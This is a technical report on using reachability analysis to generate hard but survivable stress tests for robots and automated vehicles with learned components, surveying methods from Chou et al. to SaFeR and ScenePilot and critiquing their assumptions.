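# Reachability analysis for stress testing robots with learned components

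## Background: failure sets, reachable tubes and the equation that computes them

Reachability analysis is a set of methods from control theory for computing where a moving system can go or, when run backwards, which starting situations lead to a given outcome. In robot testing, the outcome of interest is failure, such as a collision or an aircraft rolling off the runway. The analysis maps the situations from which the robot, under its own controller, will fail within a set number of seconds, and a tester can draw test cases from that map. A second map, computed for the best controller that the robot's physics allows, lets the tester distinguish failures that better software would have prevented from those that were already certain when the test began.

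The method is particularly useful for testing robots that use a neural network somewhere between sensor and motor. Engineers cannot identify a network's weaknesses by inspecting its weights, and a wrong output does not necessarily make the robot fail. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that the same prediction error on a fast drone can do far more harm near a wall than in an empty hallway. To find out which errors matter, a tester has to trace how they affect the motion of the whole robot.

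### States, controllers and failures

The *state* of a robot, written x, is a list of numbers that is enough to predict its motion once its inputs are known. For a car driving straight at a stationary obstacle, the state can be just the distance r to the obstacle and the speed v. The *dynamics* are an equation, ẋ = f(x, u), that gives the rate of change of the state for each control input u. For this car, u is how hard it brakes. The *controller*, written π, is the rule that turns sensor readings into u. The dynamics, sensors and controller together form the *closed-loop system*, in which each action changes what the robot senses next. If the controller is fixed and nothing outside disturbs the robot, the starting state determines all of its later motion.

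The *failure set* contains the states that count as failure. Engineers describe it with a function l(x) that is zero or negative on failure states and positive elsewhere. This function is usually the distance from x to the nearest failure state. For the car, l is r.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, can brake at up to 5 m/s² and cannot swerve. Its learned detector registers the obstacle only when it is 30 m away, and the car then brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, here 40 m. If the car starts 50 m from the obstacle, a controller that braked at once would stop it with 10 m to spare. The car under test instead holds its speed for the first 20 m and hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2·5·30) = 10 m/s.

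That collision is an *avoidable failure* because some other controller would have stayed safe from the same state. From any start nearer than 40 m, no controller could avoid the collision. The *feasible region* is the set of states from which at least one controller can avoid failure.

The range of starting distances that count as avoidable failures depends on the time horizon. The car starts braking 30 m from the obstacle and hits it 2 seconds later. With a horizon of 10 seconds, it can cruise for 8 seconds before braking, which takes 160 m, so every start up to 190 m ends in a collision. Starts between 40 m and 190 m are avoidable failures. A start at 200 m is excluded only because the car hits the obstacle half a second after the horizon ends.

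This distinction also matters in law. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to require automated cars to have an accident prevention system that puts human life first where damage is unavoidable. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, argue that applying such a rule requires a formal way to decide whether a collision was avoidable. The car has to judge this correctly because giving up too early means preparing for an impact it could still have evaded, and giving up too late uses up the time it had to prepare.

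### Sets, tubes and the search for failures

A *forward reachable set* holds all the states the system can be in after a given time, starting from a given set of states. A *backward reachable set* holds all the states from which the system will be inside a target set after a given time. In their tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) also distinguish a reachable set, which concerns one exact moment, from a *tube*, which covers the whole interval up to that moment. Safety work needs this distinction. If a drone clips a branch after three seconds and flies on, it is clear of the branch at ten seconds, so its starting state is missing from the ten-second backward set but included in the ten-second tube. "Reachable tube", without further qualification, means the backward tube, which holds all starting states from which the system enters the failure set within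 a given time.

Forward sets suit a tester who knows where the robot will start and wants to check that it avoids the failure set. Exact forward sets are rarely available, so most tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set guaranteed to contain the true one and possibly much more. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the failure set, the robot won't enter the failure set. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the robot can't reach. A tester who has no particular start in mind and wants to know which starts are dangerous can use the backward tube instead.

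*Falsification* is the search, usually in simulation, for a run that breaks a safety requirement. *Verification* is a proof that no run breaks the requirement under stated assumptions. Finding a bad run shows that the system can fail, at least in the simulator, and gives engineers a concrete case to examine, but failing to find one is little evidence that the system is safe. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review falsification algorithms that need no knowledge of a system's internal workings.

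Searching by simulation is slow because each *rollout*, a simulated run of the closed-loop system from a chosen start, takes time to compute. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) estimated that a million rollouts for an aircraft that steers by camera, at about six seconds each, would have taken some 70 days, much of it spent rendering images. Many of those rollouts would pass through nearly the same states and render nearly the same images again. A backward computation avoids this repetition by working out the outcome from each state once and reusing the answer for every run that passes through it.

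Backward reachability can be used for verification or falsification. With an exact model of the closed loop and an exact solution, computing the tube verifies that every state outside it is safe. With a model sampled from a simulator and a numerical solution, the computation is better thought of as a systematic search for candidate failure states, each of which can be confirmed or refuted by a rollout.

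### The value function and its equation

Membership of the tube is a yes-or-no matter, and equations handle quantities more easily. The standard device is to ask how close to failure each run comes. Fix the controller π, start the system in state x at time t, and let ξ(τ) be its state at a later time τ. With T as the end of the horizon, the *value function* is

V(x, t) = the minimum of l(ξ(τ)) over all τ from t to T.

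V is thus the lowest value of l along the run. If V(x, t) ≤ 0, the run touches the failure set at some point and x belongs to the tube. If V is positive, the run stays clear of the failure set by a margin of V.

For the car, V is in metres. In the calculation, the car can roll through the obstacle, so a negative value measures how far past the obstacle's face the car gets within the 10 seconds.

| Start at 20 m/s | V if the car brakes at once | V for the tested car | Verdict |
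|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | −5 | −10 | unavoidable failure |
| 50 m | +10 | −10 | avoidable failure |
| 170 m | +130 | −7.5 | avoidable failure |
| 200 m | +160 | +5.6 | no failure within 10 s |

Computing V by running the system from every state would bring back the 70 days. The way around it starts from a short time step δ. The lowest l over a whole run is either the present l or the lowest value still to come from the next state onwards:

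V(x, t) ≈ min{ l(x), V(x + δ·f, t + δ) }.

Subtract V(x, t) from both sides. The left side becomes zero. The second entry in the braces becomes the change in V over the short step, roughly δ·(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f), where ∇V is the list of slopes of V along each state variable. Dividing that entry by δ leaves the minimum at zero, and as δ shrinks the relation turns into a differential equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

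The term ∂V/∂t is the change in V at a fixed state as the remaining time runs down. The term ∇V·f, which the literature calls the *Hamiltonian* and writes H, is the change in V because the state moves. Their sum is the rate at which V changes along the robot's trajectory. While the worst moment of the run lies ahead, that rate is zero, because the lowest value of l still to come stays the same as the robot moves towards it. The other entry, l − V, keeps V from exceeding the present value of l. When V equals l, the worst moment is now. The condition at T covers the case in which no time remains and only the present margin counts.

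This equation is called a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality. Chakraborty and Bansal describe it as the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. Computing a reachable tube by solving it is called *Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability*.

### Control against disturbance

The equation above covers one given controller in a world without surprises. The version that made HJ reachability a standard tool is more general, and comes from Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. It leaves the control input u open and adds a second input d, the disturbance, which can stand for wind, another vehicle or an error in the model. The two inputs compete as players in a game. The control makes the lowest l along the run as high as it can, and the disturbance makes it as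 low as it can. Only the Hamiltonian changes:

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V·f(x, u, d).

At each state, the solver uses the control that increases V fastest and the disturbance that decreases it fastest. The resulting tube contains the states from which no controller can guarantee safety against the worst disturbance, and its complement is the feasible region.

The car makes a convenient check. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works out a similar case, a point mass approaching a wall, and finds that with unlimited time the value is the distance minus the braking distance. In the car's notation V = r − v²/(2a). Its slopes are 1 along r and −v/a along v. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at whatever braking rate b the controller chooses, so

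∇V·f = −v + v·b/a.

Full braking, b = a, makes this zero, and weaker braking makes V decrease. When a car cruises at 20 m/s without braking, V falls by 20 m every second. V reaches zero 40 m from the obstacle, and the collision becomes unavoidable. The tested car's detector responds half a second later.

Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance respond to the control's present choice but not to its future ones. Real disturbances such as wind don't react to a pilot, but the rule slightly favors the player that enlarges the tube, so the analysis errs on the side of safety. As the CMU Intent Lab explains, this advantage matters only when control and disturbance can't be separated in the dynamics. When they can, ordinary state feedback works just as well. A larger source of pessimism is the treatment of constants that aren't known exactly, such as the mass of a payload. Such a constant enters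 the game as a disturbance that can change value at every instant, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that this can be excessive.

In earlier theory, the outcome of such games depended only on the system's state at the final moment, so a control could steer the system into the failure set and out again before time ran out without the failure being counted. They fixed this by giving the disturbance an extra input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics and can freeze the motion once the system has failed. In the equation, this replaces H with the smaller of H and zero. The cap l − V in the more recent papers has the same effect.

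Changing the optimisation inside H changes the question that the tube answers.

| Hamiltonian | States in the tube |
|---|---|
| ∇V·f(x, π(x)) | the tested controller fails |
| min over d of ∇V·f(x, π(x), d) | the tested controller fails under the worst disturbance |
| max over u, min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) | no controller can rule out failure |
| min over u of ∇V·f(x, u) | some sequence of inputs, however foolish, leads to failure |

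Zhao and colleagues call a tube "maximal" if it contains every state from which some input reaches the target, and "minimal" if it contains every state from which every input does. For a stress test, it is useful to subtract the best controller's tube from the tested controller's tube, because the remaining states are the avoidable failures. This comparison is fair only if both tubes allow for the same disturbances. Otherwise, the best controller in gusts can look worse than a tested controller in still air.

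### Solving the equation on a grid

Few problems have a closed-form answer like the car's. The usual solver lays a grid over the state space and stores one value of V at each node. It starts at the end of the horizon, where V equals l, and works backwards in time. In Derajić's description, the solver begins each step by estimating the slopes of V at every node from the neighbouring values. It uses these slopes to compute H and adds H times the length of the step to the stored value. It then lowers any value above l to l.

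The first step adds to the tube a thin layer of states that are one step away from failure. Each later step adds another layer, until the steps add up to the horizon. If the tube stops growing, it is also correct for any longer horizon.

V usually has kinks, where its slope jumps and it can't satisfy the differential equation in the ordinary sense. For an aircraft on a runway, for example, l is the distance to the nearer edge, so l has a kink along the centreline. Mitchell and colleagues prove their result for the "viscosity solution", a generalised solution that exists and is unique despite the kinks. They approximate it with *level set methods*, numerical schemes that track a moving boundary as the points where a function equals zero.

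By their theorem, the exact solution describes the exact tube, but a computed tube can come out slightly too small. Mitchell and colleagues state that their scheme aims for the most accurate answer and that its error may go either way. They measured this error on a pursuit problem in which one vehicle turns to catch an identical one that turns to escape. Compared with about 240,000 points on the true boundary known from theory, the largest error was about one grid cell and the average was below 3 per cent of a cell. They also ran roughly 1,600 cases from recorded air traffic over northern California and Nevada, counting any approach within five nautical miles as failure. They detected every potential conflict with the tubes, with three false alarms. This is a strong result, but for a model with three state variables and no learned component.

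The solver needs f(x, π(x)) only at the grid nodes, so it can handle a learned controller without a formula for π. We only have to run the neural network once per node and store the output.

The grid's drawback is that its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem engineers call the *curse of dimensionality*. With 101 points per axis, a system with three state variables needs 101³ nodes, about a million, which take up some 4 megabytes at four bytes per value. Five state variables need about 10¹⁰ nodes and 42 gigabytes, and a sixth multiplies both figures by 101. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three dimensions and found four or five slow but feasible. In 2026 Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six, a gain of about one dimension after two decades of faster hardware.

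Within the limit, the solver can be fast. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) solved a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 nodes over a 20-second horizon in two seconds or less on a single graphics card. When a camera and a neural network are in the loop, rendering an image for every node may take longer than running the solver. Chakraborty and colleagues report about 19 hours for a five-dimensional grid computation of this kind. Two of their five dimensions were time of day, with three settings, and cloud cover, with two, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a grid with five finely divided axes would take.

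Bansal and colleagues describe methods that raise the limit by splitting a system into smaller coupled parts and recombining their tubes. These methods have handled quadrotor models with up to ten state variables, but they depend on structure in the dynamics that a neural controller will often destroy if it reads every state variable at once. Later work also raises the limit, by storing V in a neural network instead of a grid.

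### The TaxiNet task

Much of the research on learned perception uses the same test case, TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from images of the runway taken by a camera on its right wing. The network came from Boeing, whose engineers gave a version to a team at Berkeley to analyze, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The version varies between studies, but the task is much the same.

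The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at a constant v = 5 m/s. Its state has three parts: the *cross-track error* p, which is the sideways distance from the centreline in metres; the *downtrack position* y along the runway; and the *heading error* θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. They change according to

ṗ = v sin θ, ẏ = v cos θ, θ̇ = u.

An aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the centreline drifts sideways at about 0.87 m/s and, if uncorrected, drifts 10 m in under 12 seconds. The 2024 and 2025 papers use these equations. Chakraborty and Bansal print the sine and cosine swapped, which would make an aircraft aligned with the centreline move sideways at 5 m/s.

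At each moment the X-Plane flight simulator renders the camera image for the current state. The network turns the image into two estimates, p̂ and θ̂, and a hand-written steering law turns the estimates into a rate of turn:

u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂).

The law comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), which uses the expression in brackets as the steering angle. The tangent appears because a wheeled vehicle's rate of turn is its speed divided by its wheelbase, times the tangent of the steering angle. With a speed of 5 m/s and a wheelbase of 5 m, speed divided by wheelbase is 1, so this factor doesn't appear in the law.

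The angles here are in degrees. An aircraft 5 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead gets a wheel angle of 3.7 degrees back towards the middle. Lin and colleagues work in radians, so the gain of 0.74 in the earlier papers becomes 0.013 in theirs. The other gain is 0.44 in either unit because it multiplies an angle to give an angle.

The aircraft fails when it is 10 m or more from the centreline, so l(x) = 10 − |p|. This is more lenient than Boeing's main requirement, which was to stay within 1.5 m, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. A reachable tube for the 10 m line therefore shows where the aircraft leaves the runway, but doesn't include cases where it drifts 8 m from the centreline and comes back.

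The state includes downtrack position because the view changes as the aircraft rolls forward, and the network's errors change with the view. The steering law and the failure set don't depend on downtrack position, so with perfect estimates of p and θ, the aircraft would behave identically at every point along the runway.

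## From 2018: generating driving tests that are hard but survivable

In simulation, a tester who can put other cars anywhere can make a self-driving car crash whatever its software does, for example by having a slow car cut in a few metres ahead when the self-driving car is moving fast. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) starts from this problem. If "do not crash!" is the only requirement, a search for failures finds many such cases, and engineers learn nothing from them. Testers can rule them out by hand, with limits on how close and how slowly the other car may cut in. But if the limits are too loose, they still allow unavoidable crashes, and if they are too tight, they exclude the hardest tests the car could survive.

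Chou and colleagues proposed computing the limits. They define an interesting test as a starting state and a disturbance that together make the tested controller fail, plus a certificate that the failure was avoidable.

### Starting at the edge of the feasible region

The certificate is a *controlled invariant set* S of safe states. For every state x in S, there is an input u that keeps the next state F(x, u, d) in S for every disturbance d the model allows. If the system starts in S, a controller that always chooses such an input keeps it safe forever. The largest such set is the feasible region for an unlimited horizon and a worst-case disturbance.

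For the braking car from the Background, the boundary of S at 20 m/s lies 40 m from the obstacle. A car starting 100 m away at that speed can survive in many ways, but one starting 41 m away has to brake almost fully and almost at once. Chou and colleagues expected starts on or near this boundary to expose the most failures.

They work with linear or nearly linear models, for which a program can build S out of *polytopes*, flat-faced shapes defined by linear inequalities. To sample the boundary, they fix every state variable except the last at values from a regular pattern, then solve for the smallest and largest values of the last one that lie in S. If S consists of several overlapping polytopes, they drop the points that fall inside another polytope.

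Besides a starting state, a test needs a disturbance that makes driving harder, such as a lead car that brakes or a road that bends. Chou and colleagues find one by solving the *dual game*, which swaps the two players' roles so that the disturbance drives the state towards the unsafe set and the control counts as interference. The computation works backwards from failure. It first collects every pair of state and disturbance (x, d) for which the next state is unsafe under every possible control input. It then collects the pairs that lead, again under every control input, to a state from the first step, and so on. The states in all these pairs form the dual game's *winning set*. From any of these states, the tester can force a failure in a finite number of steps by applying the d stored with each state reached.

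A start in S can't belong to the winning set, because some controller can survive from there. So the dual strategy can be used only after the tested controller makes a mistake and lets the car leave S. Until then, a heuristic picks the disturbance. Chou and colleagues enclose S in the smallest ellipsoid that covers it and treat the outer layers as more dangerous. At each step, they choose the disturbance d that pushes the next state as far out as possible, given the control input. This isn't guaranteed to succeed. There can also be a gap between S and the winning set, because the programs may compute both conservatively. For starts in that gap, the method doesn't establish whether failure was avoidable.

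### Cruise control, lane keeping and Comma AI

The cruise-control test has three state variables: the speed of the tested car, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The lead car's acceleration is the disturbance. The tested car has to keep a gap of at least 4 m and at least the distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds at its current speed. Chou and colleagues compared nine controllers without tuning them carefully. Six were simple feedback rules that push the speed towards a target. The other three were *model predictive controllers*, which use a model of the car to plan several steps ahead.

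When the lead car braked as hard as the model allowed, all six simple controllers broke the requirement in every run. The two predictive controllers with the longest planning horizons broke it in 23 to 29 per cent of runs. Each of these failures was avoidable, because all the starts lay in S. Maximum braking was sometimes a harder test than the dual game. One controller crashed in every run under maximum braking, but in only about 63 per cent of runs under the dual game, whose strategy picks any disturbance that guarantees an eventual violation, without favouring severe ones.

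The results gave less support to the expectation about the boundary. With a braking lead car, starts deep inside S led to failure about as often as starts on the boundary. A car with a large gap ahead accelerates to its target of 20 m/s and then approaches the slow lead car at full speed. Chou and colleagues conclude that boundary starts mainly expose failures in the first moments of a run, which should dominate when the lead car accelerates instead. Their own figures support this only weakly. With an accelerating lead car, boundary starts broke the full requirement more often than interior starts for four controllers, less often for four and equally often for one.

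The lane-keeping results fit the expectation better. The car travels at 20 m/s and must stay within 0.9 m of the lane's centre, and the curve of the road is the disturbance. On a straight road, one simple controller left the lane in 22 per cent of runs from interior starts and 58 per cent from boundary starts. A predictive controller that planned only two steps ahead never failed on a straight road, but it left the lane in every run when the curves came from the ellipsoid heuristic and the dual game.

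Chou and colleagues also tested Comma AI, an open-source driving package from the company of the same name. They gave its control code exact road geometry instead of camera images and connected it to their simple car model, so the results are a poor guide to its behaviour on a real road. Comma AI never hit the lead car, but even with no disturbance it broke the following-distance rules in 15 per cent of runs from interior starts and 44 per cent from boundary starts. In lane keeping, the original code left the lane in at most 1.4 per cent of runs on a straight road, and in every run on curves generated by the heuristic and the dual game. A version with one vehicle equation changed to suit the simulator left the lane in under 4 per cent of runs on both kinds of road. Chou and colleagues repeated examples of the runs that had left the lane, adding a supervisor that overrides any input leading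 out of S. The car then stayed in its lane, which shows that those departures were avoidable.

A comparison with S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, shows how much the certificate adds. S-TaLiRo searched at random for starts and lead-car behaviour within limits that Chou and colleagues set by hand. In 100 searches it found 68 failures of Comma AI, of which 51 started in S. For the other 17, there is no proof that any controller would have survived. These made up a quarter of Comma AI's failures, compared with only about 5 per cent for the six simple controllers. This is expected because, as a controller improves, its avoidable failures disappear and the unavoidable ones make up more of what a search finds. A perfect controller would fail only in impossible situations, and a tester without a feasible region could not tell that it was perfect.

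However, the certificate depends on the limits in the model. Chou and colleagues assume that the lead car never brakes harder than a gentle 0.97 m/s², and they hold the tested car to a comfort limit of about 2.9 m/s². With both cars at 20 m/s, the 1.7-second rule requires a gap of 34 m. A lead car in an emergency stop at 7.9 m/s², the physical limit that their data imply for a mid-sized car, would halt in about 25 m. The follower would then have about 59 m in which to stop, but would need about 68 m at the comfort limit. A start that is survivable in the model can therefore lead to a crash on the road, and a start that the model rules out can be survivable if the follower may brake harder than the comfort limit.

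### Shrinking the drivable area

Chou and colleagues compute one set that covers every state, which is practical for three or four state variables, but a street with five cars has far more. In the same year, Althoff and Lutz avoided this problem in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*. They measured how much room for escape a single traffic situation leaves, then edited the situation until little room remained.

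The measure is the *drivable area*, which is the size of the road surface that the tested car could be covering at a given moment, across all motions from its start that reach the end of the time horizon without a collision. The car has many ways to avoid a collision if this area is large, and a crash is unavoidable if it is zero.

Write A(x₀) for the list of drivable areas at successive time steps, where x₀ holds the starting positions and speeds of all the vehicles. The tester chooses a small target list A_ref, and the program looks for a change Δx that brings A close to it. No formula connects x₀ to A, so the program nudges each starting value in turn, recomputes the drivable area and records the change per unit of nudge. These records form a matrix B, and for small changes

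A(x₀ + Δx) ≈ A(x₀) + B·Δx.

The squared distance between the right-hand side and A_ref is quadratic in Δx. Minimising it while keeping every speed within the allowed range and every predicted area nonnegative is a *quadratic program*, a standard problem with fast solvers.

The approximation is good only near x₀, so a step that looks safe in the formula can eliminate the drivable area. When that happens, a binary search tries to repair the scenario. It takes the starting value with the most influence on the area, moves it halfway back to where it was before the step, and checks whether there is again some drivable area at every moment. If not, it halves the remaining distance, and after a set number of attempts it moves on to the next most influential value. If nothing helps, the algorithm restores the previous scenario. Otherwise, the quadratic program resumes from the repaired scenario until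 further steps bring no improvement.

Althoff and Lutz tried this on one invented scene and two from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. On a two-lane street in Munich, the program moved the cars in the right lane closer together until the tested car could only just fit between them to pass a parked vehicle. On a country road, it moved an oncoming truck into a 60 m stretch of roadworks that left one lane open, so the tested car had to brake hard for the truck and then get through the gap before a second car arrived. The three scenes took 0.4, 6 and 35 seconds to compute on a laptop processor.

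In all three scenes, the program also raised the tested car's starting speed. In the invented scene, where a static obstacle blocks the lane, the speed rose from 20 to 44.8 m/s (161 km/h). The car can still avoid a crash, but a sensible *planner*, the software that chooses the car's path, would not have let it approach that fast. The test therefore examines how a planner responds to a bad start, not the decisions that led to it. Althoff and Lutz ran no planner on their scenes, so their results show that the scenes leave less room, but not that planners fail in them.

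A year later, Klischat and Althoff's *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms* replaced the quadratic program with evolutionary search, which improves a population of candidate scenarios over many rounds. This copes better with drivable areas that change abruptly, and it extends the method to intersections. The search adjusts three numbers for each vehicle, which shift its position, speed and acceleration along its lane, and a repair step stops the other vehicles from colliding with one another. Generating a scenario took 22 minutes for an intersection with three other cars and well over three hours for a highway with 13 other vehicles. In the intersection scenario, a car from the left ignores the tested car's right of way and forces it to brake hard or swerve. The other driver would be to blame for a crash there, but Klischat and Althoff still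 want the planner to protect its passengers.

Klischat (2023), in *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles*, connected the search to an automated pipeline called Scenario Factory. It extracts road maps from OpenStreetMap, fills them with simulated traffic and then makes the traffic more dangerous, so testers no longer depend on recordings. The dissertation also describes a faster way to compute reachable sets that keeps the over-approximation small. Klischat and Althoff argue that a non-empty drivable area ensures that a collision-free path exists, but this holds only for the exact area. Even a slight over-approximation can leave a small drivable area when no collision-free path exists, and the search steers scenarios towards such small areas.

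### Neural networks take over the feasible region

In the scenes above, the other vehicles follow paths fixed in advance. A more demanding opponent reacts to the tested car. Training one takes thousands of simulated runs, with a check at every step that the tested car can still avoid a crash, so spending hours of computation on each scene is impractical. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, therefore used driving data to train a neural network to recognise the feasible region.

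The failure function l used here is crude. In this report's sign convention, it is +1 when every other vehicle is more than 10 cm from the tested car and −18 when one is closer. The data are 300,000 recorded interactions. Two thirds come from two driving programs in ordinary simulated traffic, and the last third comes from one of these programs while hostile cars attacked it.

The method fits two networks. Q(x, u) estimates the value of taking action u in state x and driving as well as possible afterwards, and its training target is

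(1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state and γ = 0.98. This is the step-by-step relation for V from the Background, with a slight discount on the future. V(x) should then equal Q for the best available action. The data contain only the actions that some driver took, so Chen and colleagues fit V to Q with a lopsided error. Cases in which an action did better than V predicted weigh nine times as much as cases in which it did worse, which pulls V up towards the best action in the data.

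The finished network guides the training of the attacking cars. If the tested car is in the feasible region and remains there at the next step, an attacker earns reward for reaching a point on the tested car's route. If the tested car is outside the region at either step, the training signal favours actions that restore its way out. The attackers learn to crowd the tested car without trapping it, although they are still physically able to trap it.

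Chen and colleagues ran the attackers at intersections in two towns of CARLA, a driving simulator. The tested car used Expert, a hand-written driving program with access to the simulator's true state. They compared FREA with the same attackers trained without the region, with attackers penalized whenever the tested car leaves the region, and with KING, an earlier method that adjusts the other cars' paths by gradient descent. For runs that ended in a collision, "No way out" in the table is the share of time steps at which the network classified the crash as unavoidable.

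| Attackers | Collisions, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | No way out, Town05 | No way out, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | – | 66.0% | – |
| Trained without the region | 37.5% | 30.0% | 35.6% | 51.2% |
| Trained with a penalty | 11.3% | 24.3% | 34.9% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.7% | 31.1% | 27.2% |

FREA produced more near misses than ordinary simulated traffic and far fewer collisions than the unconstrained attackers. Its results also depended less on which driver it had trained against. PlanT, a transformer-based planner, collided in 61 per cent of Town05 runs against unconstrained attackers trained on Expert, and in 45 per cent against those trained on PlanT itself. With FREA, the figures were 10 and 9 per cent.

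A low collision rate, though, may mean either that FREA removed the impossible tests or that it made the attackers less aggressive. The "no way out" columns can't show which, because their values come from the same network used to train FREA's attackers, which gives FREA an advantage on that measure.

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems, the soft constraint and the circular score. It learns the region the same way, from another 300,000 interactions, but applies it while the attacker drives. A transformer trained on recorded traffic from Waymo, the robotaxi company, rates 3,969 possible motions, each a combination of acceleration and rate of turn, by how likely a human driver is to make them. Twice a second, the program takes the 20 most likely motions and predicts where each would lead. Among those that leave the tested car a way to avoid a crash, it picks the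 one that brings the attacker closest. If none does, it picks the one that the network rates least bad.

Cui and colleagues score each generator twice. In the first pass, the tested car replays its recorded path without reacting, and the collision rate measures how well the generator targets the car. In the second pass, a learned planner called DiffusionPlanner drives the car, and the *solution rate* is the share of scenes the car survives. The figures below are for 1,000 scenes of Waymo traffic.

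| Generator | Collision rate, replayed car | Solution rate, DiffusionPlanner |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR without the region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |

The comparison of SaFeR with and without the region is the best evidence that a learned region is useful. Adding the region lowered the collision rate by 7 percentage points and raised the solution rate by 34 points. On 1,000 scenes from nuPlan, a second set of recorded traffic, SaFeR had a collision rate of 75.7 per cent and a solution rate of 80.1 per cent, against 59.0 and 69.1 per cent for FREA.

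Any scene that DiffusionPlanner survives is survivable, but a low solution rate doesn't show that the other scenes are unsurvivable, because a better planner might have escaped. Cui and colleagues infer from ADV-BMT's rate of 32 per cent that most of its collisions are theoretically unavoidable, but the figure is equally consistent with hard, fair tests that DiffusionPlanner failed. DiffusionPlanner also drove the tested car in a third of the data from which the network learned the region. SaFeR may therefore have learned to produce scenes that this planner can handle, and Cui and colleagues report no results from a second planner to check this.

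### A formula in place of the learned region

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to learned regions of this kind. They say FREA's region depends on the controller and so fails to separate what the tested software can survive from what physics permits. This is wrong about the region's definition, since Chen and colleagues define it over all possible policies and collected data from more than one driver for that reason. But the objection is partly right in practice, because the network's training data contain only the escapes that two drivers attempted.

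ScenePilot replaces the learned region with a formula. Ruan and colleagues begin with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and remove its cautious elements. They assume that both cars react instantly and brake at their limits, and work out the gap needed along the road and across it. If a collision threatens in one direction, they credit the distance the cars could open up in the other direction before impact. Let g₁ and g₂ be the remaining shortfalls, each as a fraction of the gap needed. The feasibility score is

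σ = 1 − √(g₁² + g₂²),

and a negative score counts as an unavoidable crash.

The learned part of ScenePilot is a separate network that estimates how close the tested car is to failing. The attacker trains to raise this risk while σ stays above a threshold. When σ falls below the threshold, or is about to, the training signal switches to feasibility, much as in FREA. The threshold cycles through eight levels, from the physical limit to a comfortable margin, and a tester can use it to adjust the difficulty. Ruan and colleagues found that the attackers' collision rate during training fell from 38 per cent at the lowest thresholds to 7 per cent near the top of the range and zero at the highest setting, 0.35.

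They tested ScenePilot on SafeBench, a benchmark of standard traffic scenarios in CARLA, against three drivers trained by reinforcement learning. For every route they kept the ten most dangerous runs. The drivers collided in 89.3 per cent of these scenes, compared with 83.1 per cent for ChatScene, the strongest of seven other generators. These drivers are weak, and each receives only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its rate of turn and whether a vehicle is in front. More capable software did much better. In 100 left-turn scenes, TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, collided in 16 per cent, and CARLA's autopilot in 11 per cent. In KING's scenes, they collided in 4 and 9 per cent, respectively.

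Ruan and colleagues report that ScenePilot spends fewer moments in physically impossible states than ChatScene, but they measure this with σ, the score that ScenePilot trains on. Retraining gives more independent evidence. They retrained one of the drivers on ScenePilot's scenes from eight routes, then tested it on a mix of scenes from several generators on two other routes. Its collision rate fell from 85.4 to 7.2 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent after retraining on ChatScene's scenes. A driver with the same four inputs could therefore survive most of these encounters. Some of the improvement may come from more cautious driving that avoids the critical moment. Ruan and colleagues accepted only versions that completed more than 30 per cent of the route, to exclude a car that simply stops.

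The formula has errors of its own. It limits the tested car's braking to 3 m/s², at which a stop from 20 m/s takes 67 m. At the 7.9 m/s² in Chou and colleagues' data, the stop takes about 25 m, so the formula can classify a crash as unavoidable when a real car could have stopped well before the collision. It can also classify a situation as feasible when it isn't. If the gap is 60 per cent short in both directions after the credit for swerving, σ is still 0.15, which counts as feasible. The square-root rule is a convenient way to combine two numbers, not a solution of the reachability equation, so it does not establish Ruan and colleagues' claim that no combination of braking and steering can prevent a crash when σ is negative.

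### Crashes with the wrong label

If the feasible region is too large, the generator builds impossible tests, and engineers blame the planner for crashes it could not have prevented. They eventually notice this error, after spending days trying to fix a planner that has nothing wrong with it. If the region is too small, the generator avoids hard tests that a good planner would pass, and engineers mistake real faults for bad luck. The test results don't reveal this error, because the omitted tests never run.

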